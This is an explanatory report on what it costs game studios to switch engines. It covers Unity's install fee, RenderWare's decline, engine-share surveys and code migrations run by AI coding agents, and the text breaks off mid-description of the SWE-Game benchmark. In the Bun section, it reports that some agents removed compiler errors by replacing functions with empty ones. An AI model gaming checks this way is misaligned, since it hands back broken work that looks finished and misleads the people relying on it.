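The layer also limits what a studio gets from its engine. Flores wrote the collision checks, pathfinding and menus for *Oni Hunters* separately from Unity, which is manageable in a 2D game with a retro style. A 3D shooter needs lighting, physics and character animation that would take a small team years to write, so its developer depends on the engine's versions. Studios that benefit most from an engine's features generally have the most to rebuild if they leave.

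### Why published ports understate the usual cost

People who give up on a port seldom write about it, so the published cases lean towards games that were easy to move. Some of the most quoted times measure only how long it took to get a game to start in the new engine, after which it still needs a working interface, weeks of testing and a build for each device. None of the five accounts covers a console release.

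Unity and Godot both run C#, so these developers could keep using the same language. Unreal uses C++ and its own visual scripting system, so a studio moving there from Unity would have to rewrite even its simplest game code. Only one of the five games, *Road to Vostok*, is the kind of 3D shooter for which studios most often choose Unreal, and it took the longest of the finished ports with recorded times.

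The time lost in a port also depends on team size. A solo developer knows every part of the game and has nobody to coordinate with. In a larger studio, designers can't add levels while the scenes are moving between engines. If a port stopped a ten-person team for three months, the lost time alone would be about 4,800 hours, more than the 3,000 in the earlier example. The real loss would be smaller because artists can often keep working, but programmers' logged hours don't include it.

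On the other hand, these ports took longer than they might have. Byte Arcane chose to reorganise its old code during the port, which a studio in a hurry could postpone. All of these developers were also learning Godot as they went, so a second port by the same people would be faster.

Software tools offered limited help with switching engines at the time. AppLovin, an advertising company that competes with Unity, backed UniFree, an open-source project to convert Unity games to other engines. More than a month after the fee announcement, GameFromScratch reported that the project had not developed and seemed to have been a marketing stunt.

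### Replacing a single component

Replacing a piece of middleware usually takes much less work than replacing an engine, because less of the game depends on it. In the maze game, the code might call FMOD to start the ball's rumble and then send it the ball's speed on each frame. To switch sound systems, a programmer rewrites those calls and a sound designer rebuilds the rumble in the new tool. The walls, the coins and the rest of the scripts stay the same.

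Prices that MCV collected from the PlayStation 3 era reflect this. FMOD cost $6,000 for a game's first platform and $3,000 for each further one. SpeedTree, which makes trees and plants, cost $10,000 per project per platform. Unreal Engine 2, the previous generation of Epic's engine, had a list price of $350,000 plus 3% of the game's wholesale revenue. A game on three platforms with $10 million in wholesale revenue would therefore owe $12,000 for FMOD, $30,000 for SpeedTree and $650,000 for Unreal. Much of the gap exists because an engine does far more than a sound library. But a vendor can also charge only a small premium for a component that a studio can replace in a few weeks.

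MCV observed that component makers found it harder to raise prices as their products became sturdier and simpler to use. A studio could add Quazal's networking component in a couple of days, for instance, and could presumably replace it with a rival that was as easy to install. FMOD now charges $6,000 for the $1 million game in the first section, the same as it charged for a single platform back then, despite years of inflation.

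Exchange formats made components easier to combine. Kaydara, a Canadian animation company, created FBX to link motion-capture data with hand animation, and Autodesk later acquired the format when it bought Kaydara's owner. By the time of MCV's article, more than 30 companies supported it. Sony started a second format, Collada, which passed to an industry consortium and can also describe physics and shaders. These formats also help a studio change engines, because it can take its characters and animations with it. But an FBX file stores the shape of a coin, not the rule that touching it earns a point, so the formats do little to reduce the most expensive parts of a port.

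Some components are harder to replace than others. A new tree generator changes the scenery, but a new physics system changes how objects move, and designers may have to retune every slope and jump. So Havok's physics is probably harder to replace in a finished game than SpeedTree.

Specialist components can also make it easier to leave an engine. FMOD and Wwise work with both Unity and Unreal, so a studio that builds its sound in either tool can keep most of that work when it changes engines. If it had used Unity's built-in sound tools, it would have to redo the work. Using FMOD or Wwise does make the studio dependent on a second supplier, but one that is much easier to leave than the engine.

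### Are games better for using licensed tools?

What a studio gains by moving depends partly on how much licensed tools help. *Trade-offs to using standardized tools* (Miric, Ozalp and Yilmaz, 2022) found that console games built with middleware sold better on average but were less novel.

The details come from Miric and Ozalp's 2020 working paper, an earlier version of the study. It covers 1,112 releases for the PlayStation 2, PlayStation 3, Xbox and Xbox 360 between 2001 and 2010, counting each platform version of a game separately. Third-party middleware was just starting to spread on consoles, so some studios used it while others still wrote everything themselves. For each release, Miric and Ozalp counted the licensed components, such as Havok or Unreal, and looked up its US revenue.

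The researchers measured novelty from written descriptions of the games. For each year, a program turned the descriptions of all earlier games into word counts and drew a boundary around them. A new game counted as novel if its description fell outside the boundary, and its distance from the boundary was its novelty score.

Each extra component was associated with 29% higher revenue, after controlling for publisher, genre, year and team size. That difference is less than a fifth of the typical spread in revenue between games. Each extra component was also associated with a novelty score 0.003 lower, on a scale where similar games typically differ by about 0.005. No game with three components fell outside the boundary.

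Studios choose their tools, so these patterns might reflect the kind of studio that buys middleware. To address this, Miric and Ozalp used a 2004 change in US visa rules that made it harder to hire skilled foreign workers and harder for those already employed to change jobs. Studios that already had many such programmers could keep them more cheaply, so they had less reason to license tools that replaced programming. These studios did use less middleware after the change, and the estimates again linked middleware to higher sales and lower novelty. But the estimates were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The method also can't rule out that the visa change affected games other than through middleware, for example by changing what studios spent on programmers.

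In a summary for the Strategic Management Society, the three researchers attribute the higher sales to cheaper prototypes, work that teams can do in parallel, and tools that many earlier users have debugged. An engine that a coding agent writes for one game would have no earlier users to find its faults. The study is therefore some evidence against the idea that developers will soon need no ready-made engine. It provides little evidence on whether Unity is better than Godot, since both are ready-made engines.

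*Software Development Kits and Product Innovation*, by Chang and Kim, reports a more favourable result on novelty. Chang and Kim studied 6,751 game companies founded between 2000 and 2017 and compared those using commercial engines with similar companies that built their own. They recorded whether each company's games combined technical features or themes in a way no earlier game had. *Batman: Arkham City*, for example, was the first to combine crime, law enforcement, superheroes and detective work.

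| Type of new combination | How often games had one | Difference with a commercial engine |
|---|---|---|
| Technical features | 2.0% | 6.7 points higher |
| Themes | 15.8% | 15.3 points higher |
| Both at once | 0.6% | 0.45 points lower |

Commercial engines apparently let companies experiment more freely within each area, but made it slightly harder to invent a new technology and a new theme that depend on each other. The second result is fragile, because Chang and Kim found no significant difference with one of their four methods.

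The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chang and Kim found strong benefits from commercial engines only from 2012 on. In earlier years, which are almost exactly the ones Miric and Ozalp studied, the engines brought no clear gain in new technical combinations and may have reduced them. The studies also use different measures, and a game can combine familiar themes in a new way and still have a description that resembles many others.

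After 2012, the technical benefit appeared only among users of Unity and Unreal, the engines with by far the most customers. Chang and Kim think large engines earn more, add more features and so give developers more to combine. If they're right, a studio that leaves for a small engine may lose some creative range as well as paying for the port. But ambitious studios may prefer the leading engines, which would produce the same pattern.

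### The studio depends on the vendor, but its staff can leave

Licensed tools make it easier for a studio to find the skills it needs outside the company. *Technology Diffusion, Human Capital and Employee Mobility* (Miric and Ozalp, 2026) studied how this affected careers in console games between 1995 and 2005. Until about 2001, most studios wrote their own tools, and experience with them was of little use to other employers. Then RenderWare, Unreal and Havok became common across the industry.

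The tools spread much faster in shooters than in other genres, according to Amsterdam Business School, where Ozalp works. This let Miric and Ozalp compare how often people who made shooters changed employer with how often people in other genres did. They also separated creative staff, such as designers and artists, from programmers, because middleware took over part of the programmers' work and made the creative staff more productive.

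Creative staff became more mobile as the tools spread. For programmers, working with middleware made no difference to mobility, according to Miric and Ozalp's replication materials. Their skills had become more portable, but the tools also did some of the work studios had hired them for, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The growing popularity of shooters in those years could also have increased hiring, but it should have helped programmers too, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups.

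People also moved more often between projects that used the same middleware. An earlier working paper on the same industry, *Standardized Tools and the Generalizability of Human Capital*, found the largest increase in mobility among workers who already knew the tools. Workers also became less likely to leave the games industry.

Developers can take Unity experience to thousands of other studios, whereas experience with an in-house engine is useful mainly at the studio that owns it. A studio that relies on Unity can therefore hire people who need little training, but its rivals can just as easily hire its staff away. It also becomes less able to work without licensed tools. In Miric and Ozalp's working paper, the link between middleware and higher sales came mainly from companies with experience of using it. Such companies build up skills that only work with licensed tools and let their own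 engine programming lapse, so returning to an in-house engine would mean hiring and training engine programmers again.

Standard tools therefore give more freedom to workers than to employers. When a studio moves to a less common engine, its staff's experience becomes worth less to other employers, and some staff may ask for more money or leave. Slower hiring recurs every year, so it should be subtracted from the yearly gain from the rival engine, not added to the one-off switching cost.

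Suppose the mid-game studio hires two people a year, and each takes an extra month to become productive because few candidates know the new engine. At $60 an hour, that costs $19,200 a year and cuts the annual gain from $60,000 to $40,800. Over three years the studio gains $122,400, which would cover a $90,000 port but not the $180,000 one. The hiring cost would fall if more people learned the new engine, or if employers stopped caring which engine a candidate knows.

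## What happened when engine owners gave customers a reason to leave?

Twice since 2000, the owner of a leading game engine has given its customers a strong reason to leave. In 2004 Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, bought the company behind RenderWare, an engine that many of EA's competitors used. In 2023 Unity announced a fee for each installation of a game. Neither event involved AI, but the two are the closest thing to an experiment on how studios behave when staying with an engine suddenly looks worse.

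### RenderWare under Electronic Arts

The British company Criterion, which also made the *Burnout* racing games, developed RenderWare. It spared studios much of the hard work of programming for the PlayStation 2. *Grand Theft Auto III*, released in 2001, used RenderWare and sold millions of copies. In 2004 Criterion's chief executive, David Lau-Kee, claimed that between a fifth and a quarter of published games used the company's technology, according to MCV.

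EA's purchase that year left other publishers dependent on a competitor. To get help with an unfinished game, they would have to show it to EA's employees, and EA's own teams could expect the newest versions of RenderWare first. If EA stopped selling RenderWare, a studio without the source code could not fix the engine.

EA eventually withdrew RenderWare from sale. Felix Roeken, who ran the German engine maker Trinigy, told MCV that the purchase had badly shaken trust in middleware. He said some customers wrote their own technology, while others, mostly publishers, reviewed how they worked and looked for a new supplier. Trinigy sold a competing engine, so it stood to gain from the idea that RenderWare's customers were looking for a new one. But both reactions did occur. Rockstar, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, built the fourth game in the series (2008) on an in-house engine. In July 2005,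 Epic's Mark Rein was already claiming that many developers were using Unreal Engine 3 for the new consoles instead of building their own engines (Harris, 2005, *Mark Rein speaks out about next-gen development*).

EA's own teams provide the best evidence on why RenderWare failed, because they had no reason to distrust EA. Game Developer's *EA's Gordon Talks Renderware Failure, Ubisoft Acquisition* reports that EA once planned to base much of its technology for the new consoles on RenderWare 4. By 2007 it had licensed Unreal instead. EA's chief creative officer, Bing Gordon, told Sheffield (2007), in *Bing There, Done That*, that RenderWare had not received the parts it needed for the new consoles and that a couple of EA's teams had been left waiting for it. He said EA had repeatedly underestimated Epic and overestimated its own engineers, and had probably stuck with RenderWare too long. By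 then, most of Criterion's staff had gone back to making games.

Weak support for the new consoles was therefore enough to lose a customer that had strong reasons to stay. SPOnG, a games news site, concluded from the interview that EA had mismanaged RenderWare and had not bought it to keep it from competitors. That seems right, since a company trying to deprive its rivals of an engine would probably not have planned its own games around it.

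Distrust and weak support both gave everyone else a reason to leave, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The two may also be connected, since an independent Criterion would have lost its income if it had been late with PlayStation 3 support, while EA's income came from games.

The new consoles also reduced the extra work of leaving RenderWare. The Xbox 360 arrived in 2005 and the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and studios had to redo much of their technology for the new machines whichever engine they used. Federal offices with IBM's old 1400 computers were in the same position. RenderWare's collapse is therefore poor evidence of what a studio would do if it were unhappy with its engine's owner in the middle of a console generation.

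### Unity's fee per installation

Unity announced its fee on 12 September 2023, to start the following January. The fee applied only to games that passed thresholds for both revenue and installations. On the free plan, these were $200,000 in the past year and 200,000 installations in total, and each further installation cost $0.20. For Unity Pro customers, the thresholds were $1 million and one million installations, and the fee started at $0.15 and fell with volume.

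The cost could be large for free games, which need many players to earn much. Suppose a free mobile game made with Unity Pro earns $1.2 million a year, has passed both thresholds and gains 100,000 installations a month. Its developer would owe $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, which is 15% of the game's revenue. Ten Pro seats cost about $20,000 a year at the time.

The fee also covered games that studios had already released. Computer Enhance's *Game Development Post-Unity*, a programmer's essay, objected that Unity was changing its terms retroactively after explicitly ruling out anything like a royalty. According to switching-cost theory, a vendor might be tempted to do this because a studio with a finished game has the most to rebuild and so is least able to leave over a new charge.

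Ten developers told one games site that Unity's fee threatened everyone in the industry, and many of them were looking at other engines. Mega Crit publicly said it would abandon Unity unless the company backed down. A group of mobile publishers, including Azur Games, turned off Unity's advertising service in their games. Replacing an advertising service is much easier than replacing an engine, so these companies could reduce Unity's income immediately. Advertising was also Unity's larger source of income.

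Unity apologised and changed the terms on 22 September. It exempted the free plan and any game earning less than $1 million a year, limited the fee to games made with the next major version of the engine, and capped it at 2.5% of revenue. Some developers were "deeply happy" with the changes, but others were still worried and considering other engines, according to GamesRadar+'s *Game devs react to Unity's updated fee and apology*.

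For the mobile game above, the cap would have cut the annual charge from $180,000 to $30,000. If moving the game to another engine cost $180,000, as in the earlier example, avoiding the fee would have covered the cost of the move within a year under the original terms, but only after six years under the revised ones.

Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, left in October 2023. Unity cancelled the fee on 12 September 2024, exactly a year after announcing it and before releasing the version it applied to. Instead, Unity raised the price of Pro by 8% and Enterprise by 25%.

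### Many planned to leave and few did

The research firm Omdia found in late 2023 that 70% of Unity users planned to change engines. In November 2024, two months after Unity cancelled the fee, the figure was still 36%, according to Game Industry Library, which summarises industry reports. Among users of other engines it was 14%. Only 30% of developers said they were happy with Unity.

Far fewer developers had moved. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event, surveyed 3,000 developers for its 2024 report. WN Hub's *Over the past year, a third of game developers…* reports that 7% had changed engine in the previous 12 months and 28% had begun to consider it. About a third of respondents used Unity at the time. Even if everyone who switched had come from Unity, which is unlikely, Unity would have lost about a fifth of its users. However, the survey covered only the first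 weeks after the announcement, and studios in the middle of a game could hardly have moved by then.

WN Hub also reports that 51% of developers were interested in switching to Godot. This is presumably 51% of those who had changed engine or considered it, since those two groups together made up only 35% of respondents.

Revenue fell in the Unity division that includes the engine, but it is hard to say how much of the drop the fee caused. The division's third-quarter revenue was $189 million in 2023, $147 million in 2024, $152 million in 2025 and $165 million in 2026, which was still 13% below the 2023 figure. Unity was also shutting down consulting and film-effects work in the same division, so it lost less revenue from engine customers than the total drop.

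The number of developers is even less informative. Unity (2026) says it has data on nearly five million developers who have used its engine or related services, but that total would include a student who opened the editor once.

### Engine shares by kind of developer

Published engine shares differ widely, mainly because they cover different groups of people. Some of the most quoted shares come from the GMTK Game Jam, an online contest run by the YouTube channel Game Maker's Toolkit, where entrants make a small game within a few days. Holfeld's *On the relevance of the Godot Engine* (2024) collects the jam's figures up to 2023, and WN Hub's *Unity is no longer the leader* (2026) gives the later ones. JetBrains's survey had few respondents from big-budget studios, and it counted every engine a developer used, so its shares add up to more than 100%.

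For commercial games, Carless's *How's PC game engine usage changing?* identified engines from the files of more than 33,000 games on Steam. VG Insights' *The Big Game Engine Report of 2025* (2025) estimated how many copies each engine's games sold on Steam. The mobile figures come from a survey by the trade site PocketGamer.biz, as quoted in an automated digest, Game Industry Library's *What percentage of game developer use a custom engine*. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) asked designers, programmers and artists which single engine they mainly used.

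| Group | Date | Unity | Unreal | Godot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMTK Game Jam entries | July 2023 | 59% | | 19% |
| GMTK Game Jam entries | July 2026 | 34% | 3% | 47% |
| Hobbyists (any use) | 2025 | 57% | 28% | 31% |
| Mobile developers | Winter 2024–25 | 66% | 22% | 8% |
| Games released on Steam | 2025 | 49% | 20% | 7% |
| Steam games earning over $500,000 | 2025 | 54% | 23% | 4% |
| Copies sold on Steam | 2024 | 26% | 31% | Under 2% |
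| Professional developers (main engine) | Early 2026 | 30% | 42% | 5% |

Nearly half of the game jam entries use Godot, but its share shrinks steadily as more money is involved. Its 2025 Steam shares may be slightly too low, because Carless's scan can miss Godot games whose files are set up differently, as it missed *Buckshot Roulette*.

Godot's 5% in the GDC figures is its share among all developers who answered the question. The 11% that articles often quote is its share at independent studios less than five years old, and GDC found lower use at established ones. *Godot Just Beat Unity's Nine-Year Streak* (2026), on the site GameVibe, wrongly gives 42% as Unreal's share at large and mid-sized studios. That is its share among all developers, and its share was 59% at mid-sized studios and 47% at the largest.

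The same article reports that Godot was the engine of choice for 12% of developers in Omdia's latest survey, up eight points in a year. That is more than twice GDC's figure. Omdia and GDC surveyed different groups of developers, so both figures could be accurate, but a threefold rise in one year doesn't fit Godot's slower growth on Steam.

Unreal led Unity by 12 points in GDC's 2026 survey, after the two engines were level in the previous two surveys. GDC isn't sure that this is a sharp change, and Unreal's lead could come largely from who took part. In 2026 GDC put the question only to people whose jobs involve using an engine, while in earlier years it asked a wider range of people. Also, 54% of all its respondents live in the United States, and a big studio can have many employees who each answer the survey. By number of games on Steam, Unity is far ahead.

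Unity's share of Steam releases was 53% in 2021, 52% in 2022 and 50% in both 2023 and 2024, according to VG Insights. The share was already falling before Unity announced the fee, and it didn't fall faster in the year after. Godot rose from 0.9% of releases in 2020 to 7.1% in 2025, but Carless found that it took little share from Unity or Unreal. Games with no recognisable engine fell from 27% of releases in 2017 to 13% in 2025, and GameMaker, an older engine for 2D games, lost about two percentage points. Many of Godot's new users may have come from smaller engines or from writing their own code.

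### What the game jam numbers hide

Unity's share of the jam's games fell from 59% in 2023 to 34% in 2026, but the number of Unity games was either level or down by about an eighth, going from between 3,500 and 4,100 to about 3,600. The share fell much further because the jam grew from between 6,000 and 7,000 entries to more than 10,000. Godot games rose from about 1,200 to 4,900 over the same period.

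The totals can't show how many individuals switched. Some people who used Unity in 2023 probably entered with Godot in 2026, and newcomers may have replaced them on Unity. But most of the change in share comes from extra Godot entries, and a good part of those must be from people new to the jam. This pattern is closer to the gradual switch led by new users that Farrell and Klemperer describe.

Godot Engine (2026) reports that Godot's share of the Global Game Jam, which many schools and universities host each January, also jumped between 2023 and 2024 and has grown consistently. The project hopes that the next generation of developers will use Godot even more. Students who learn Godot first do not have to switch from Unity to use it. If they later join a Unity studio, the effort of learning a new engine favours Godot.

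### Large studios gave up their own engines

The largest shift in commercial games has been studios giving up the engines they built themselves, and it had little to do with Unity. Among Steam games that sold at least 1,000 copies, the share made with in-house engines or others too small to list fell from 71% of releases in 2012 to 13% in 2024, according to VG Insights. The share of Dutch developers using their own engine fell from about 30% in 2018 to 15% in 2024, according to Game Industry Library.

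Several well-known studios switched to Unreal for new games. CD Projekt announced in March 2022 that it would make its next *Witcher* game with Unreal Engine 5 instead of its own REDengine. Crystal Dynamics made a similar announcement about *Tomb Raider* a few weeks later, and Microsoft's Halo Studios followed in October 2024. CD Projekt kept REDengine for the 2023 expansion to *Cyberpunk 2077* because that game already ran on it.

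According to VG Insights, a public engine has proven quality and lets a studio start work immediately, avoid maintaining an engine and hire from a larger pool of trained staff. The disadvantages are the cost of moving, the loss of control and the risk that a dominant supplier raises its prices. Unity had just demonstrated the risk of price rises when Halo Studios announced that it had chosen a commercial engine anyway.

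Maintenance explains much of this. Suppose a studio employs 40 engine programmers for 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour. They cost $4.8 million a year, or $19.2 million over a game that takes four years to make. Unreal's standard 5% royalty would reach that amount only if the game grossed about $385 million. For most studios, Unreal would be much cheaper, even if they kept a few engine programmers to adapt it. A studio whose games regularly earn more than that has less reason to move. This fits the data on the biggest sellers, since 46% of games with more than a million sales still use in-house or other unlisted engines. (Large publishers usually negotiate their own terms with Epic, so the real threshold is probably higher.)

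These moves show that studios can leave an engine despite high switching costs, but that the process is slow. VG Insights estimates that a new version of Unreal takes three or four years to show up in released games. CD Projekt's new *Witcher* game is still unreleased more than four years after the company's announcement.

Unreal's share of Steam releases rose one or two points every year from 2020 to 2024, with no jump after Unity's announcement. Its share of copies sold rose much faster, from 19% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, but a few huge successes such as *Black Myth: Wukong* account for much of that increase, so Epic shouldn't expect a similar gain every year.

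### Do switching costs explain who moved?

The theory predicts fairly clearly that people starting small new projects will switch engines first, commercial studios will switch between games, and games in progress will mostly stay on their current engine.

The broad pattern fits the idea that developers switch more readily when they have less to lose. Godot has done best among game jam entrants, who start an empty project every time and lose only what they know about the old engine. In commercial games, where studios carry over code, tools and staff, Unity has kept about half of Steam releases. The port records in the last section show that a full move can take months of a developer's time, which may explain why so few of the 70% who planned to leave did so quickly.

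But the same pattern would appear if Godot were less suitable for commercial work. A weekend game doesn't need a console version or advanced 3D graphics. In that case, commercial studios stayed because Godot offered them little, and they would have stayed even if porting took no time or money.

In GDC's survey, 54% of developers at independent studios more than five years old mainly use Unity. At younger independent studios, 41% mainly use Unreal and 11% mainly use Godot, both higher shares than at the older studios. Godot's weaknesses in 3D and on consoles can't explain why the younger studios also chose Unreal more often, since Unreal is strong in both. It seems more likely that studios that chose an engine recently chose more freely, while older ones kept what they had. However, the groups also differ in team size. About three-quarters of respondents at the younger studios work in teams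 of fewer than 20, while about two-thirds of those at the older studios work in larger teams.

The theory is less accurate for new commercial projects. In every case considered earlier, the hypothetical studio starting a new game switched engines, even with higher retraining costs. Real studios starting new games have mostly stayed with Unity. At Steam Next Fest in February 2026, an event where developers show demos of upcoming games, 52% of 3,500 games used Unity and 9% used Godot, according to Game Industry Library. Carless found a similar share for Godot, 8.6%, among all the unreleased games he scanned.

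The simplest reason for studios to stay is that Unity removed most of the gain from leaving. It softened the fee within ten days and cancelled it within a year, so a studio choosing between the two engines in 2025 was mainly comparing features and seat prices. Studios that stayed could also reuse more of their code, assets and skills from earlier games, a factor the example largely left out.

Studios may also still be moving. If a game takes three or four years to make, one begun on a new engine in early 2024 will come out in 2027 or 2028. Steam releases up to 2025 mostly reflect engine choices made before the fee. Unreleased games are a better guide, but many of them were started before September 2023 and some will never come out.

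Some developers have avoided the choice by using more than one engine. In JetBrains' survey, 18% of developers at mid-size and independent studios used Godot, while 5% of respondents to GDC's survey said it was their main engine. The two surveys covered different groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from studios that use Godot for prototypes or side projects.

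### The effect of broken trust

Unity's price for a typical studio soon returned to roughly what it had been, but its reputation did not recover. A developer who stays must now consider that Unity might try something similar again. Suppose a studio thinks there is a 20% chance each year of a new $180,000 charge. The expected cost is $36,000 a year, or $108,000 over three years. That is six times the $18,000 that the earlier example allowed for retraining before a new game, but well below the $180,000 for porting a game in progress. Distrust could therefore lead the studio to choose another engine for its next game while keeping the current one on Unity.

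It would also explain why 36% of Unity users still planned to leave after the fee was gone. People who have already learned Godot have another reason not to come back, because they would have to spend time on Unity again and their Godot skills are now valuable. Either way, a vendor that causes a wave of departures can't fully undo it by restoring the old price.

Open-source engines benefit most from this kind of distrust. Unity could change its terms because it owns the engine, but nobody can withdraw the licence on a version of Godot that a studio already has. Buyers of RenderWare had a similar problem in 2004, when the obvious protection was a copy of the source code. Most still moved to another company's engine or wrote their own, because no free engine at the time could do what they needed.

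### Other explanations for Godot's growth

Godot was growing well before Unity's announcement. Its share of the GMTK Game Jam rose from 12% in 2020 to 19% in July 2023, two months before the announcement. Holfeld found that its share of games on itch.io, a site where hobbyists publish small games, rose from 2.5% in 2018 to 5.6% in September 2022, with growth taking off in 2020. Most of these users were amateurs. In Godot's own 2022 poll, 84% of respondents said they used it as a hobby.

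Godot's share was 37% at the next jam, in August 2024. If it had kept growing by about three points a year, it would have reached 22% or 23%, so something added roughly 14 points in 13 months. The share then rose by only two points in 2025 and by eight in 2026, to 47%.

Unity's fee is the most likely cause of the 2024 jump. Nothing else in those 13 months gave so many Unity users a reason to look elsewhere at once. Its effect is hard to isolate because Godot 4, a major new version, had come out in March 2023. Few entrants would have had time to learn it before that year's jam, so the 2024 jam was also the first real test of the new version. Global Game Jam data can't separate the two causes either, because both occurred between its January 2023 and January 2024 events.

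Godot's improvement matters more for later years and for commercial games. GamesIndustry.biz's *Two years after the Unity controversy, how are things going with Godot?* attributes Godot's growth to better 3D graphics and console support through W4 Games, as well as to the reaction against Unity. Better features would produce steady growth, and Godot has grown more steadily on Steam than in the jam. But the causes overlap. The community contributed more to Godot after 2023, so some of the improvement is an indirect result of the fee.

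**Price** explains little of the change among hobbyists, who pay nothing for either engine, but it may matter for larger studios. Game Industry Library's *2025 Game Developer Survey*, an investor's survey, found that studios of every size planned to use Unity less, and attributed this to the higher seat prices that replaced the fee. Like the 70% in Omdia's survey, these were plans, which have been a poor guide to what studios do.

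Teaching spreads an engine slowly, because schools have to rewrite their courses and students take years to graduate. It is a better explanation for the long rise in the Global Game Jam than for a sudden jump, though online tutorials can change much faster than university courses.

**AI tools** can't have caused the 2024 jump, because coding agents were not yet good enough to build much of a game, and Claude Code came out only in early 2025. *Godot Just Beat Unity's Nine-Year Streak* argues that agents have since helped Godot, because Godot stores scenes as text that agents can edit directly. This could have contributed to Godot's renewed growth in 2026, when agents were in wide use. But *Slay the Spire 2*, the first Godot game to sell millions of copies in a week, came out that March and could also have attracted the new developers.

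The AI explanation is weaker for professional studios so far. In GDC's 2026 survey, 36% of respondents used generative AI at work, and 47% of those used it for help with code, which is about 17% of all respondents. GDC collected the answers before coding agents spread widely in 2026. AI can therefore hardly explain the engine shares that GDC found at the start of the year, and most games that studios have since started with agents are still in development.

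## How far do coding agents lower the cost of moving?

Coding agents have cut the human work in some large code migrations from months or years to weeks. They have helped less with games so far, mostly because it is hard to test automatically whether a game still plays as it did.

### How an agent-run migration works

The developer of *Sigil of Kings* worked through thousands of compiler errors by hand. An agent-run migration goes through similar stages, but dozens of agents can work at the same time. Anthropic (2026), which sells Claude Code, has published the method its own developers use to move programs from one language to another. For a game, it would go roughly like this:

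1. Agents map which files depend on which. With the developer, they write a rulebook that gives the new engine's version of each pattern in the old code, and they list whatever has no counterpart.
2. They translate a few files as a trial, correct the rulebook and throw the trial files away.
3. They translate all the files in batches, and separate agents look for mistakes in each batch.
4. They compile the new version and fix the errors.
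5. They start the game, fix the crashes and run the same tests on the old and new versions. Wherever the results differ, they repair the new one.

If the same mistake turns up in many files, the developer changes the rulebook and the agents translate those files again.

An agent can use compiler errors and failed tests to find its next task and to check when that task is done. Agents can therefore work on steps 4 and 5 for days with little supervision, as long as the tests cover what matters. Without tests, a person has to play the game, notice what is wrong and describe it.

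Code that compiles can still be badly wrong. A programmer who blogs as vjeux asked Claude to port *Pokémon* code to Rust and got thousands of lines that compiled. But Claude had simplified anything complicated and defined a Pokémon's move differently in two files, so the files didn't work together.

The tests also have to run on both versions. Anthropic warns that tests in the old language often call internal functions that the new version won't have, so developers should rewrite them to check only the program's external behavior. It also recommends running the tests on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail. In the maze game, a test could replay the same key presses in Unity and Godot and compare the scores and the remaining coins. The ball's path is harder to compare because two physics systems rarely roll a ball identically, so someone has to decide how much difference players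 would accept.

### Bun and other large migrations

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, moved from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes the move in unusual detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments.

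Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files and then ran up to 64 agents at once. The agents translated all 1,448 files before compiling anything, and then had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty ones, until Sumner gave the reviewing agents stricter instructions.

Bun was unusually well prepared for step 5. Its tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they also worked on the Rust version, and they make more than a million checks on each operating system. At first 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The tests missed 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) checked this independently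 and found the names of 563 Rust files inside the program.

The agents' work would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port by hand, which would cost $360,000 at the $60 an hour used in the earlier examples. If Sumner worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, the agents and Sumner's time together cost about $173,000, roughly half as much as the manual port, with about 98% fewer human hours. The saving would be larger at typical Silicon Valley salaries and smaller after counting the security reviews and repairs that followed. Sumner also says the team would never have done the port by hand, so the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig.

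Anthropic reports that its developers ported ten packages, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long, within a month. One developer, Mike Krieger, turned a Python tool into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend without an existing test suite. He compared the old and new versions on seven realistic tasks and discarded two complete attempts before keeping the third. Claude then wrote broader tests, ran them for four nights and found smaller faults. The main part of this port used 27 million tokens, against about 6.6 billion for the Bun port (excluding text the agents reread from a cache). The cost of a port therefore depends on much more than its length.

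Google, which sells coding tools, has similar results from its own code. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a target of at least a 50% speed-up. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that agents made some migrations of YouTube's machine-learning models 6.4 to 8 times faster. The models moved from TensorFlow to JAX, two toolkits for building such models. Such a move took several months of an engineer's time by hand, but producing the code with agents took a few weeks, after which experts reviewed it.

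Google's migration of its YouTube models is closer to a change of game engine than Bun's move was, because it changed the toolkit beneath the code, much as moving a Unity game to Godot does when the game keeps its C#. Google's system could check each part of a model numerically, by searching for the input on which the old and new versions differed most. A game is harder to check this way because no single number shows whether a jump feels right.

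Google's largest migration lets its software run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. In *At Google, the future is multiarch* (2025, updated December 2026), Ranganathan and Dobson put the total at about 60,000 packages. With newer models, the share of failing tests that Google's agent could fix rose from 30% to 73.5%. The engineers spent most of their early effort on fragile tests, build systems and settings, rather than on the processor differences they had expected to cause most of the trouble. The developer of *Sigil of Kings* ran into the same sort of problem in Godot.

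Agents can also keep a translation up to date while the original changes. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a system that translated Codex CLI, 648,000 lines of Rust, into Python. The system also translates later changes to the Rust version and checks the result against benchmarks. A studio could similarly keep adding levels to the old version of its game during a port, though it would also need a way to convert each new scene.

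KDAB (2026), a consultancy that sells migration work, argues that none of these projects was a one-click job and that tests can miss mistakes even when they run every line of code. KDAB has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the 19 faults in Bun support it.

### SWE-Game: 41 games from Godot to Unity

*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly tested agents on moving games from Godot to Unity. It used 41 small Godot games, 24 in 2D and 17 in 3D. The median game has 3,367 lines of code and 32 scenes, and the largest has 11,024 lines. For each game, the agent received the Godot project, the design document, the art and sound, a gameplay video and a prepared Unity project. It had to build a Unity version with the same controls, rules and progression, and it could not run Godot inside Unity.

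The score out of 100 has five parts:

- **Mechanics (35%)** covers whether actions have the right effects, such as whether touching a spike costs health.
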